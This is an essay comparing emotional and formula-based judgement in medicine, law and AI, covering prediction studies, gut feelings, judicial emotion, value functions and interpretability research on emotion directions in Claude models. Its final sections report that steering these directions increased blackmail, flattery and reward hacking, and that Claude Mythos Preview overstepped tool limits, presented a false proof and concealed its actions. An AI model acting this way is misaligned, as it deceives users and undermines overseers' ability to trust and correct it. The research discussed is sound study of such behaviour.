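The sociologist Ernest Burgess published one of the first comparisons of psychiatrists' predictions with a simple count in 1928. For each of 3,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois, he took 21 facts, such as the crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted how the prisoners would do on parole. They were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

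The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with a formula's in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them. It also describes a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Of 56 patients who went into remission, a 30-item scale had correctly picked out 90 per cent and the hospital's psychiatrists 52 per cent. But many of the scale's items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character.

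Grove and Meehl separate the information used in a prediction from the method of combining it. A formula can include a clinician's rating, or a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn. It could also include a nurse's worry, as some warning charts already do.

Grove and other colleagues later pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour that compared clinicians with formulas. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 per cent. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the formula's information and more. Their training and experience made little difference.

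A newer review, *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), is more favourable to clinicians. It compared them with statistical models at predicting how patients would fare, looking first at *discrimination*, the ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure is the area under the curve, which is the chance that a method gives a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The median was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians. Of 124 comparisons, 31 favoured the models, 35 favoured the clinicians, and the rest showed no significant difference.

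The models did better on *calibration*, which means that events given a 20 per cent risk happen about 20 per cent of the time. A doctor who estimates every patient's risk at twice its true level can still rank the patients perfectly, but will mislead a patient who is deciding whether to have an operation. Only four studies compared calibration, and 39 of the 41 in the review had a high risk of bias, so I would put little weight on the exact figures.

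These studies show that a procedure without affect can predict many outcomes about as well as professionals can, and sometimes better. The comparisons did not separate the professionals' feelings from the rest of their thinking, so they don't show that feelings caused the professionals' worse predictions.

### Choosing the outcome and spotting the exception

Somebody has to decide what a formula should predict. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its designers had trained it to predict medical costs, which it did well. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra care from about 18 to 47 per cent.

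Predicting costs more accurately would not have exposed the fault, because cost was the wrong thing to predict. Obermeyer's team found the fault by comparing medical records, which requires no particular emotion, but they presumably looked because somebody thought unfairness to sick people mattered.

Meehl himself raised the problem of cases a formula doesn't cover. If a formula correctly gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, any sensible person will overrule the formula. The dying man who has asked for comfort is a similar exception to a hospital's warning chart, and designers can't foresee every such case.

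Professionals too often judge a case to be an exception. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians could overrule a formula, and found that the clinicians generally did worse than if they had followed it. A feeling that a case is different is therefore useful only if it occurs mostly in cases that really are different.

### Involvement as part of skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence, thought that the formulas left out what experts do best. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described five stages of skill. A novice nurse follows rules that anyone could apply, such as calling a doctor when the pulse passes a certain rate. As an advanced beginner, she starts to recognise signs that the rules don't define, such as the look of a patient in shock. She now notices far more than she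 can deal with, and to become competent she must choose what to concentrate on.

According to the Dreyfuses, a competent nurse feels responsible for a choice that no rule made for her, and is pleased or upset by the result. These feelings teach her which responses work. At the proficient stage, she sees at once what matters in a situation but still has to work out what to do about it. An expert usually sees what to do as well. On this account, a nurse who protects herself from regret by telling herself that she followed the rules will not progress beyond competence.

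Patricia Benner applied the model to nursing in *From Novice to Expert* (1984), using interviews and observation on hospital wards. The expert nurses described sensing that a patient was in trouble before the measurements changed. In later work on intensive-care nurses with Christine Tanner and Catherine Chesla, she argued that emotional involvement, with the right distance from the patient, was part of what made these nurses good.

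Her method could show how nurses experience their skill, but not how often they are right. Colleagues and supervisors chose the experts, and the nurses chose which cases to describe. Nurses are unlikely to describe a night when they felt uneasy about a patient who then went home well. The formula studies are also evidence against the model, because experience made little difference in them.

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, a critic of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied it in firefighters and nurses, agreed that intuition is trustworthy where the situation offers regular cues and people find out promptly whether they were right. A ward nurse often learns within hours whether her patient got worse, but a family doctor who sends a child home may never hear what happened. If he doesn't find out that he made a mistake, he can't regret it and learn from it.

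### Alarm and reassurance

Stolper, van Bokhoven and colleagues (2009), in *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice*, asked 28 Dutch general practitioners (GPs) about the parts of diagnosis that go beyond step-by-step reasoning, and the GPs described two feelings. A doctor with a *sense of alarm* feels that something is wrong without objective grounds, is unsure how the illness will develop, and thinks that someone must act to prevent harm. A doctor with a *sense of reassurance* is sure what to do and how things will go, sometimes without a diagnosis. A GP may feel reassured even about a patient who is unwell, such as someone they are sending to hospital with chest pain.

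Alarm usually came from something that did not fit, such as a patient who told a familiar story differently. One GP recalled a man with a tight chest who looked well, had no pain on exertion and almost no family history of heart trouble. The GP distrusted the situation anyway, and the man turned out to be having a heart attack. The GP said that after this case he would not mind if the next four patients he referred had nothing wrong with them.

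His story doesn't show how often such feelings are wrong, but it suggests that they are affective, as do other GPs' reports of sensations in the abdomen and a faster heartbeat. In larger studies, doctors usually only tick a box for "gut feeling", which may cover anything from dread to a mild hunch. Those studies therefore test intuition directly, and emotion only to the extent that the two occur together.

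### Two infections out of six

The best-known of these larger studies, *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012), covered 3,890 children in Flanders who had seen a GP or community paediatrician with an acute illness. At the end of each visit, the doctor recorded a clinical impression, based on the history and examination, of whether the illness was serious, and also recorded whether they had a feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why.

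Clinical impression suggested that the illness was not serious in 3,369 children. Six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling | 2 | 44 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

We can work out three measures from this table:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of sick children whom the feeling picked out: 2 ÷ 6 = 33 per cent.
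- *Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that were right: 2 ÷ 46 = 4.3 per cent.
- The *likelihood ratio* compares how often the feeling occurred in sick and in well children. It occurred in 33.3 per cent of the sick and in 44 ÷ 3,363 = 1.31 per cent of the well, and 33.3 ÷ 1.31 is about 25.5.

A ratio of 25.5 is very high for a medical sign, but most of the alarms were false because serious infection was so rare in this group. A child's risk was about 1 in 560 overall, about 1 in 23 when the feeling was present, and about 1 in 830 when it was absent.

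Acting on the feeling could have caught two of the six missed infections, but with 44 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the doctor does next. Sending 22 healthy children to an emergency department for every sick one found is expensive and frightening. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague, and clear instructions to the parents about when to come back. That seems worthwhile to me for a possible case of sepsis, but it is a judgement about how bad a missed infection is compared with a false alarm, and we can't derive that judgement from the likelihood ratio.

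The main weakness is that there were only six cases. If doctors had not felt uneasy about one of the two children, the sensitivity would have halved, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 7.9 to 82. Doctors also did not always act on the feeling. Of the 21 children in the whole study who were admitted to hospital with a serious infection, doctors did not refer nine at the first visit, although they had felt uneasy about four of them.

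Doctors' unease about a child had recognisable causes. They felt it more often when the child was breathing fast or wouldn't laugh, and much more often when the parents said this illness was different from earlier ones, so some of the unease began with the parents. Doctors could also be swayed by the wrong signs. They were less likely to feel uneasy about a child with diarrhoea, though diarrhoea can be an early sign of sepsis.

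Senior doctors had these feelings less often than less experienced doctors, and their feelings were no more accurate. This is not what we would expect if expertise consisted largely of better-trained feeling. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that with experience, doctors learn to recognise the signs that once made them uneasy and include them in their ordinary assessment. If so, feeling might be a stage in learning to see what matters, and someone who can name a sign might no longer need the feeling to notice it.

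### England and Riga

A larger study in England found gut feeling much less predictive. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) analysed 8,377 visits by children with a cough and a respiratory infection. GPs and nurse practitioners reported a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20 per cent of the visits, compared with about 3 per cent in Flanders. Over the next 30 days, 1.8 per cent of the children who had prompted this feeling went into hospital, compared with 0.7 per cent of the others.

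That difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the child's age, symptoms and examination findings. Before the adjustment, a gut feeling was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of admission. Afterwards the odds ratio was 1.11 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.89). Two signs, wheezing and skin sinking in around the ribs as the child breathes, accounted for most of the change.

The researchers could also largely predict the feeling itself from the doctor's years of experience, the parents' reports and the recorded signs. Their model had an area under the curve of 0.82, which means that, given one child who had aroused the feeling and one who had not, it would pick out the child who had 82 per cent of the time. Crackling sounds in the chest were the strongest predictor.

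This suggests that the clinicians' feelings mostly summed up things they had already recorded, so a formula could use those things directly. The feelings still influenced treatment. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82 per cent of the children they felt uneasy about and 26 per cent of the rest, and a strong association remained after adjustment. If the antibiotics kept some children out of hospital, the feelings would seem to predict admission less accurately than they did, but Turnbull and colleagues cite two studies in which antibiotics did not reduce admissions.

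The third study comes from a children's emergency department in Riga. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician’s gut feeling*, recruited 162 children with fever, of whom 46 had a serious bacterial infection. They asked doctors about reassurance as well as alarm. Here is how alarm performed in the three studies, with the English figures worked out from the published counts before adjustment:

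| Study | Children | Alarm reported | Sensitivity | Alarms that were right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bruel and colleagues, illness not judged serious | 3,369 | 1.4% | 33% | 4.3% | 25.5 |
| Turnbull and colleagues | 8,377 | 20% | 38% | 1.8% | 1.9 |
| Urbane and colleagues | 162 | 26% | 50% | 55% | 3.1 |

More than half of the doctors' alarms in Riga were correct, mainly because so many of the children there were seriously ill. I consider the alarm weak evidence. Urbane and colleagues call it not significantly predictive, but their confidence interval, from 1.9 to 5.1, excludes a ratio of 1. The alarm also added little to the standard warning signs, which doctors had noted in 21 of the 23 infected children they were uneasy about.

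Reassurance was more informative. Doctors felt reassured about 44 of the 116 children without a serious infection and only 2 of the 46 with one. About 4 per cent of the children they felt reassured about had a serious infection, compared with 28 per cent of the whole group. Relying on this feeling could spare children blood tests and X-rays, but the 4 per cent estimate rests on only two children with serious infections, one of whom might have been very ill.

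The three studies differ too much for the later ones to refute the first. The Flemish doctors reported a feeling that went against their own assessment, while the English ones seem to have recorded unease about almost any child who was really ill. The definitions may not fully explain the different results, though. When Turnbull and colleagues looked only at children whom the clinician had felt uneasy about but rated as mildly ill, they still found no clear link with admission, although there were too few such children to rule one out.

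Carter, Roland and colleagues (2020) reviewed 12 studies of delays in treating seriously ill children, including the Flemish and Latvian studies, in *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors*. They recommend a "mandate to attend to 'gut feeling'". Their review did not include the English study. When that study is also considered, a duty to look again seems better supported than a duty to trust the feeling.

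### Cancer and nurses' worry

Gut feelings may be more accurate when doctors know their patients well. In a 2020 review of GPs' gut feelings about cancer, Claire Friedemann Smith and colleagues found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times higher when a GP had recorded a gut feeling. The feeling became more predictive as the GP's experience and familiarity with the patient increased, which fits Benner's account better than the Flemish results do. GPs also said they sometimes left gut feelings out of referral letters because some specialists dismissed them.

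In 2025 Sarah Rossetti and colleagues reported a stronger, though indirect, test of nurses' worry. It was a year-long randomised trial of a warning system that, much like Wan and colleagues' model, detects when nurses check and write about a patient more than usual. The trial covered 74 hospital units and more than 60,000 hospital stays. Patients on units with the system had about a 36 per cent lower risk of dying than patients on units with usual care. They were also more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care, perhaps because staff noticed their decline sooner.

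The trial tested the alerts and did not measure anyone's feelings. But the alerts depended on nurses' responses to their patients, which suggests that these responses contain information that hospitals had failed to use. The alerts showed the nurses' concern to doctors who might not have answered a phone call about a patient with normal readings.

### The judge who should feel nothing

Test results can show whether a doctor's unease was justified, but no test shows what sentence a burglar should have received. Many lawyers have therefore tried to keep feeling out of judgement altogether. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that a good judge should be able to put aside fear, anger, hatred, love and compassion. At her Senate hearing in 2009, the future Supreme Court justice Sonia Sotomayor said, "We apply law to facts. We don't apply feelings to facts."

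In a series of articles beginning in 2011, the law professor Terry Maroney called this ideal a cultural script and argued against it. Her first objection is that judges do feel anger, pity and disgust in court, and the script stops them from admitting it. A judge who believes she isn't angry can't ask whether her anger is justified. Her second is that hiding an emotion takes effort. A trial judge needs to remember the evidence, and in laboratory studies by James Gross and others, people who tried to show no emotion while looking at upsetting pictures remembered less of what they had heard about them.

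Maroney recommends preparation and reflection instead. Before seeing photographs of an injured child, a judge might decide to study them as a doctor would, looking for what they show about the cause of the injury. She also defends some judicial anger, such as anger at a lawyer who has lied to the court, which responds to a real wrong and may rightly lead to a penalty. If the lawyer is merely slow, the judge's anger probably has more to do with the kind of day the judge is having than with the lawyer's conduct.

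Her case against suppression is convincing, but most of the evidence for it comes from people who are not judges. That evidence also doesn't show that judges who manage their emotions well reach better verdicts than judges who feel little. It supports the causal claim, that judges rely on emotion, much better than the reliability claim.

Even emotion about the case can mislead a judge. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges an appeal from a war-crimes tribunal, in an experiment that others have since repeated with a language model. Some judges read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one, which had no bearing on the legal question. This difference affected their rulings more than the precedent did. Sympathy for a defendant might properly count when a judge sets a sentence, but it doesn't help the judge work out what a rule of law means.

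### After the football

*Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (2018), by the economists Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan, tests whether emotion unrelated to the defendant affects sentencing. Eren and Mocan compared juvenile court decisions in Louisiana from 1996 to 2012 with the results of Louisiana State University's football team, using betting odds to identify unexpected losses. In the week after an unexpected loss, judges gave sentences that were about a month longer on average. Unexpected wins made no difference, and neither did losses in games expected to be close.

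Most of the effect came from judges who had been undergraduates at the university, as one would expect if disappointment was the cause. It fell more heavily on Black defendants than on white ones. Eren and Mocan found no sign that defendants or their lawyers behaved differently after a loss.

A young burglar's sentence should not depend on a football score, whatever the correct sentence is. The study can therefore show an error in judgement without an independent standard, and it is evidence against the claim that emotion always makes judgement more reliable. But Eren and Mocan inferred the judges' emotions rather than measuring them. Their result also comes from one state and one team, and laboratory studies have found that disgust unrelated to the matter being judged has almost no effect on moral verdicts. I would want to see the result repeated elsewhere before relying on the size of the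 effect.

Psychologists call an emotion *integral* if it is about the decision being made and *incidental* if it comes from something else. The judge's disappointment was incidental. It would have been the same whoever the defendant was, so it could not help him tell one defendant from another. A doctor's alarm at a drowsy child is integral, because it is a response to the child's condition and might have gone away if the child had laughed.

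The two are not always easy for the person feeling them to tell apart. The Dutch GPs said that aversion to a patient, or guilt about an old mistake, could interfere with their gut feelings, and one was sure that his stopped working when he was angry. That GP knew he was angry, but a judge who is still annoyed on Monday about Saturday's game may not notice that his mood is making the boy in front of him seem insolent.

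## Machines given signals of good and bad (1997–2026)

In *Affective Computing* (1997), Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed giving computers the ability to recognise emotions, to express them and, in some cases, to "have" them (the quotation marks are hers). A computer that watched the judge's face and listened to his voice might detect his annoyance before he did, without needing to be annoyed itself.

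### Recognising an emotion and having one

Picard's example of recognition is a piano-teaching program that monitors a pupil's face, posture and heart rate. It offers harder exercises if the pupil is interested and slows down if she is frustrated and making mistakes. In *Affective computing*, a reply to critics of the idea, Picard (2003) describes an early test in which she and her students recorded one person's muscle activity, sweating, pulse and breathing over several weeks. Their program identified the person's emotion correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. But the data came from one person, and the program only had to choose among eight emotions.

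It is easier to make a machine express emotion than recognise it. For years the Macintosh displayed a smiling face when it started up. Microsoft's animated paperclip could express emotion but not recognise it, so it would look delighted even when it had just annoyed the user. Neither display depended on an internal state resembling happiness.

Picard relied on Damasio to argue that computers should also have something like emotions. She compared the artificial intelligence (AI) programs of the time to Elliot because they had many expert rules but no way to attach value or salience to a decision. She predicted that computers would need emotions or "emotion-like mechanisms" to make decisions well.

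That phrase can cover a great deal. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue scored each position it examined, so it could treat a line of play as good or bad without following it to the end of the game. If such a score is an emotion-like mechanism, Picard was right, but her claim then means only that computers need a quick way to evaluate their options, and few engineers would have denied that.

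One of Picard's later examples is closer to emotion. Her colleague Cynthia Breazeal was working on the controls of an expensive robot with 61 degrees of freedom, or independent ways for its parts to move. Some of the vast number of possible movements could damage the robot, so Breazeal wanted to give it internal warnings that would steer it away from them. Picard said such warnings function like emotions, although she seriously doubted that machines could have feelings. In the terms used here, the warnings would be functional emotions.

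### How a value function works

Breazeal's robot needed designers to decide which movements were dangerous. In *reinforcement learning*, a program instead learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. It learns from *reward*, a number its designers have arranged to be high when things go as they want. It may also learn a *value function*, which estimates how much future reward to expect from each state.

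Suppose a robot carries medicine through a hospital, from the lobby to a corridor and from the corridor to a ward. It gets a reward of 10 on reaching the ward and nothing before that. At first, the program's estimates for the lobby and the corridor are both 0. After each move, it calculates a *prediction error*:

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the move, V(s) is the estimate for the place the robot has just left, and V(s′) is the estimate for the place it has reached. The discount γ, 0.9 in this example, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The prediction error therefore measures how much better or worse things look after the move than before. The program adds part of the error, in this case half, to its estimate for the place the robot has left. The trip ends at the ward, so the ward's value is 0.

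| Trip | Move | Prediction error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lobby to corridor | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | lobby: 0 |
| 1 | corridor to ward | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10 | corridor: 5 |
| 2 | lobby to corridor | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | lobby: 2.25 |
| 2 | corridor to ward | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5 | corridor: 7.5 |

On the second trip, the program raises its estimate of the lobby's value, although the robot has never received a reward there. After many trips, the estimates settle at 10 for the corridor and 9 for the lobby, and the errors shrink to zero.

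Then one day the robot leaves the lobby and finds the corridor full of beds. The program has learned from earlier experience that a blocked corridor has a value of only 2, so the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 9 = −7.2. This negative error signals a setback before any delivery has failed, and the program can start searching for another route.

This number has some features of affect. It can be positive or negative, large or small, and it changes what the robot does next. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described a similar signal in monkeys' brains. Dopamine cells fire when a monkey gets unexpected juice. Once the monkey has learned that a light predicts the juice, the cells fire in response to the light instead, and if the juice then doesn't come, they fire less than usual.

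But a value function can only estimate the reward that the designers chose, so the robot will track what matters only as well as that reward does. If they reward every delivery, the robot will receive a reward of 10 for taking a drug to a patient who is allergic to it, and its estimates will improve as it learns to do this faster.

### Sutskever's suggestion

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed emotion with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). Sutskever recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling any emotion after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. When Patel asked what the equivalent of emotion would be in machine learning, Sutskever answered that it should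 be "some kind of a value function thing".

Sutskever was thinking about how companies train AI models to solve hard problems. In the simplest method, a model may take thousands of steps before it gives an answer and receives a grade, and training then applies that one grade to every step. With a value function, the model could learn from a dead end as soon as it recognised one. A chess player who loses a piece knows she has made a mistake before the game ends. He also mentioned teenagers learning to drive, who can tell at once how badly they are doing and need only about ten hours of practice.

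He hedged the comparison. He said machine learning had no great equivalent of emotion yet, because value functions played only a small part in current practice. More cautiously, he suggested that emotions may *modulate* the human value function in some way that evolution has built in. He thought AI models might be able to learn something similar from the huge amounts of human text they train on, but he was not certain.

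He also told Patel that anything one can do with a value function, one can do without it, only more slowly. If emotion is like a value function, it may help people learn good judgement without being essential to it, so a system without affect might still learn to judge well. But a nurse who learned more slowly would make more mistakes with real patients.

*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises doubts about whether the story about the patient is entirely accurate. The man may not have lost all emotion, and the damage may also have affected his thinking directly. The story closely resembles that of Elliot, who had lost only part of his affect.

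The post also disputes Sutskever's claim that emotions are simple. He had told Patel that their simplicity is a strength, because simple signals inherited from our mammal ancestors still work in very different surroundings. He gave hunger as an exception, since it misleads people who have plenty of food. The post argues that emotions seem simple only because most people do not understand them well, and that most would struggle to explain how shame differs from guilt or jealousy from envy.

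Both views may be partly right. The unpleasantness of shame and guilt could be simple, even if the thoughts and impulses that go with them are not. Guilt about a broken promise directs a person's attention to the promise and may lead her to apologise. A prediction error of −7.2 indicates that something has gone wrong, but not what or where to look. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, a commentary on LessWrong, similarly says that emotions carry more information than a single number and can alert people to things they have missed. It adds that boredom pushes people to try something new, and that a system that could not be bored would need a substitute.

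According to the commentary, however, a system that is sufficiently aware of its situation probably does not need emotions. On this view, people who lose their emotions get into trouble because they had relied on them for information, which a machine could get another way.

### Needs that do not add up

The delivery robot also has nothing at stake in what it does. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed changing this by giving robots a version of homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the limits it needs to survive. They suggested building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect damage to its body and learn which sights and sounds tend to come before it. They thought that a robot with a vulnerable body might evaluate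 its actions by something like feelings.

*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program based on similar ideas, but with a simulated body and surroundings. To "survive", the program has to meet three competing needs. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms and his colleagues argue that an organism cannot simply add its needs together. Suppose an animal in a burning building scores 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If only the total of 16 mattered, the animal could halve it by moving away from the flames, but it would still suffocate.

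A footnote adds that the agent still chooses between plans by comparing a single number, called *expected free energy*, which is lower for plans that are likely to bring the agent close to its preferred states and reduce its uncertainty. The agent calculates this number from a model that keeps its needs separate, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a fatal lack of another. An ordinary value function could do something similar if it kept separate records of heat and oxygen and treated running out of either as a disaster. The argument therefore rules out simply adding the needs together, but not every way of reducing value to one number.

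The agent cannot observe its simulated body or surroundings directly. It uses limited signals from them to estimate how urgent each need is and what opportunities are available, and it tracks its confidence in its plans. It then prioritizes one need, follows the plan that seems most likely to satisfy it, and revises the plan if the results differ from its predictions. Meanwhile, it handles its other needs by routine.

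The priority depends partly on what the agent can do about each need. Solms and colleagues compare this to a lecturer whose bladder fills throughout a long lecture, but who feels the urge to urinate only at the end, when she can act on it. If the need becomes acute, she will feel it sooner. Simon's interrupt could also stop other activities once a need passed a threshold, but here the opportunity to act also affects the priority. A judge of value needs this flexibility because the same pallor can call for an emergency team for one patient and a phone call to a daughter for another.

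### What the agent does and what its designers claim

Because the agent relies on estimates, it can be wrong about its needs. Solms and colleagues want to use this in a test borrowed from animal research. Zebrafish will return to a place where they have received drugs such as cocaine, and many scientists take this as a sign that they feel pleasure, because the drugs meet no nutritional need. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would return to a place where signals had once reliably preceded relief, even after the relief stopped. The paper reports no experiment that tests this prediction.

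They admit that a program with a faulty sensor could pass the same test without feeling anything, so their case for consciousness depends on how the agent works. They argue that a feeling just is a state that is good or bad from the system's own point of view, differs in kind from its other states, and takes priority over them. Since the agent has to infer such states from the inside, under uncertainty, they think it may plausibly feel something.

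A reader can accept their description of what the agent does and still reject this conclusion. A robot vacuum cleaner might use unreliable sensors to estimate how low its battery is and how full its bin is, then decide which to deal with first. It would come close to having the features on their list, yet hardly anybody thinks such a machine feels anything. Solms and colleagues could reply that the vacuum cleaner does not use its own uncertainty to guide its choices, as their agent does. But it is unclear why this would produce an experience, and they acknowledge that some of their philosophical assumptions are controversial.

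Their claim that the agent has "skin in the game" also needs care. They cite Haugeland, who complained that computers don't give a damn. If the agent wrongly infers what it needs, it moves closer to its own end, whereas a language model faces no such consequence when it makes something up. But anyone can restart the agent after it has "died", and they also say that it is in many ways not so different from any program that learns to play a computer game.

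Solms and colleagues point out that evolution programmed our preferences too, and they are right that the origin of a preference does not show whether it is genuine. It is harder to tell whether anything is bad for the agent, or whether the simulation merely contains a state labelled as its death. A chess program also works to avoid checkmate, but checkmate does not seem to harm it.

Even real stakes might not help a robot much in a hospital. A robot that cared only about its own battery would have no reason to notice the quiet man. Man and Damasio anticipated this problem and suggested linking a robot's feelings to those of others through empathy. The patient's condition would then matter to the robot because its designers had linked the robot's own condition to the patient's.

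### Inside a language model

Language models have no body to protect. Developers train them with reward, but the training program uses that reward to adjust the model, and it need not feel like anything to the model. A trained model also normally receives no reward when someone asks it a question. To find out whether a language model has states that resemble affect, researchers have to look at what happens inside it.

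Sofroniew and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, summarises their method and criticises their interpretation. Sofroniew's team had the model write stories depicting 171 different emotions. As a language model processes text, its internal state at each point is a long list of numbers, called activations. From the stories about desperation, for example, the team extracted a pattern of activations that went with desperation, which they call a direction. They could then measure how strongly that direction appeared as the model worked on something else, or *steer* the model by adding some of the direction to its activations.

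The 171 directions are arranged roughly as psychologists arrange human emotions, by valence and arousal (how agitated or calm the emotion is). They do more than label the emotions in a text, because steering with them also changed the model's behaviour. *Functional Emotion Without Character* lists effects on how often the model resorted to blackmail, flattered users or engaged in *reward hacking* (getting a good score by cheating). For instance, adding more of the desperation direction led to more reward hacking.

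These directions still differ from human emotions in some ways. The same direction can be active whether the text concerns a fictional character, the user or the model itself. According to Peiris, the directions also follow whichever emotion is relevant at the moment and do not maintain a lasting emotional state. One would expect the same of a novelist, who may have to represent one character's despair and another's relief a line later. But steering a model towards desperation can make the model itself cheat, whereas novelists do not usually act on the emotions they write about.

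*Functional Emotion Without Character* judges the evidence by standards that philosophers have proposed for attributing beliefs to language models. It finds good evidence that the directions influence behaviour, but no demonstration yet that they produce coordinated changes in the model's appraisals, attention, memory and readiness to act, as emotions do. Researchers have also not systematically tested whether rewording a text without changing its meaning affects the readings.

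It adds that we cannot simply check whether an emotion is true, as we can with a belief, so we have to ask whether it is appropriate to the situation. This is close to the idea of fittingness. Steering experiments cannot establish fittingness, because they show what happens when researchers add a direction, not whether that direction normally becomes active in the right situations.

### Emotions or kinds of situation?

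Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, thinks the directions may represent features of a situation rather than emotions. These could include how many options remain, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. People often describe someone who is running out of options as desperate, so a search for desperation would pick up a representation of having few options, even if the model had no representation of desperation. Steering would still work because having few options and being desperate are correlated.

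Most of Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's safety report on a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, the model tried to prove something that could not be proved. The desperation reading rose as the model struggled, fell when it settled on a trivial version of the problem, and rose again briefly when it expressed doubt about that approach. Readings for hope and satisfaction then rose as the model presented an incorrect final proof.

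Peiris finds the satisfaction odd if the readings track emotions, because the model had achieved nothing. But people are often pleased with an incorrect proof until someone finds the mistake. Emotions respond to how things seem, so this episode fits either explanation.

The steering results are harder to reconcile with the emotional interpretation. When researchers increased desperation in Sonnet 4.5, the model cheated more, but its writing showed no sign of desperation. When they reduced calm, it also cheated more, but it wrote in capitals and kept interrupting itself. Peiris argues that if desperation had caused the cheating, it should have shown in the text as well. This argument is not conclusive, because a desperate person can write calmly. But the result shows that a model's tone is a poor guide to what is influencing its behaviour.

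Peiris's best evidence concerns destructive actions, such as Mythos Preview overstepping its limits while using software tools. Directions for positive emotions made such actions more common, and directions for negative emotions made them less common. A direction for perfectionism also made them less common, much as one for paranoia did, though perfectionism is a character trait, not an emotion. Both may have made the model more likely to treat the situation as one that called for care.

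The safety report also compared the emotion readings with the tasks that models preferred. The correlation with arousal was between 0.35 and 0.43, depending on the model, while the correlation with valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the readings reflected how engaged the models were rather than how positive their state was. A state counts as affect only if it is good or bad for its subject, and a preference for absorbing tasks could exist without any such state.

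Peiris points out that people can always defend the emotional explanation by finding a different emotion for each kind of misbehaviour, but one could also defend the situational explanation by finding a different situation each time. Peiris therefore proposes checking the emotion readings in episodes where Mythos Preview tried to hide what it had done. Researchers studied these episodes with another method, which separates activations into many small features, and found features connected with concealment and avoiding suspicion. The safety report gives no emotion readings for the same episodes. If those readings turned out to be flat, the hidden misbehaviour would depend on something that the emotion directions do not capture.

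The two explanations may be closer than this test suggests. Lazarus thought that emotion depends on appraising what a situation means for one's own well-being. If an internal state tracks whether options are running out and makes extreme measures more likely when they are, it functions partly as desperation does, whatever the researchers call it. But neither explanation establishes that running out of options is bad for the model.

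### Evidence from other models

Evidence from outside Anthropic is thinner. *Functional Emotion Without Character* cites earlier studies that found directions for positive and negative sentiment, truth and refusal in language models, but notes that these studies were not specifically about emotions. It also notes that the Sonnet 4.5 study had not yet been peer reviewed.

*Sparse Autoencoder Emotion Analysis in Gemma 3 1B* follows up on Anthropic's finding using a small Google model whose weights anyone can download. It explains that the structure of these representations matters because, if the directions for "excited" and "calm" had no underlying structure in common, steering might work for the emotions that researchers had tested and fail for others.

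Another study, by Wang and colleagues, traced what they call emotion circuits. According to *When Emotion Descriptors Fail*, these are the components of a language model that help produce emotional expression in its output. In Picard's terms, such circuits belong to expression. A model might need them to write a convincing love letter, but they might have no influence on its judgement of which patient a doctor should see first.

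### Are today's systems affect-free?

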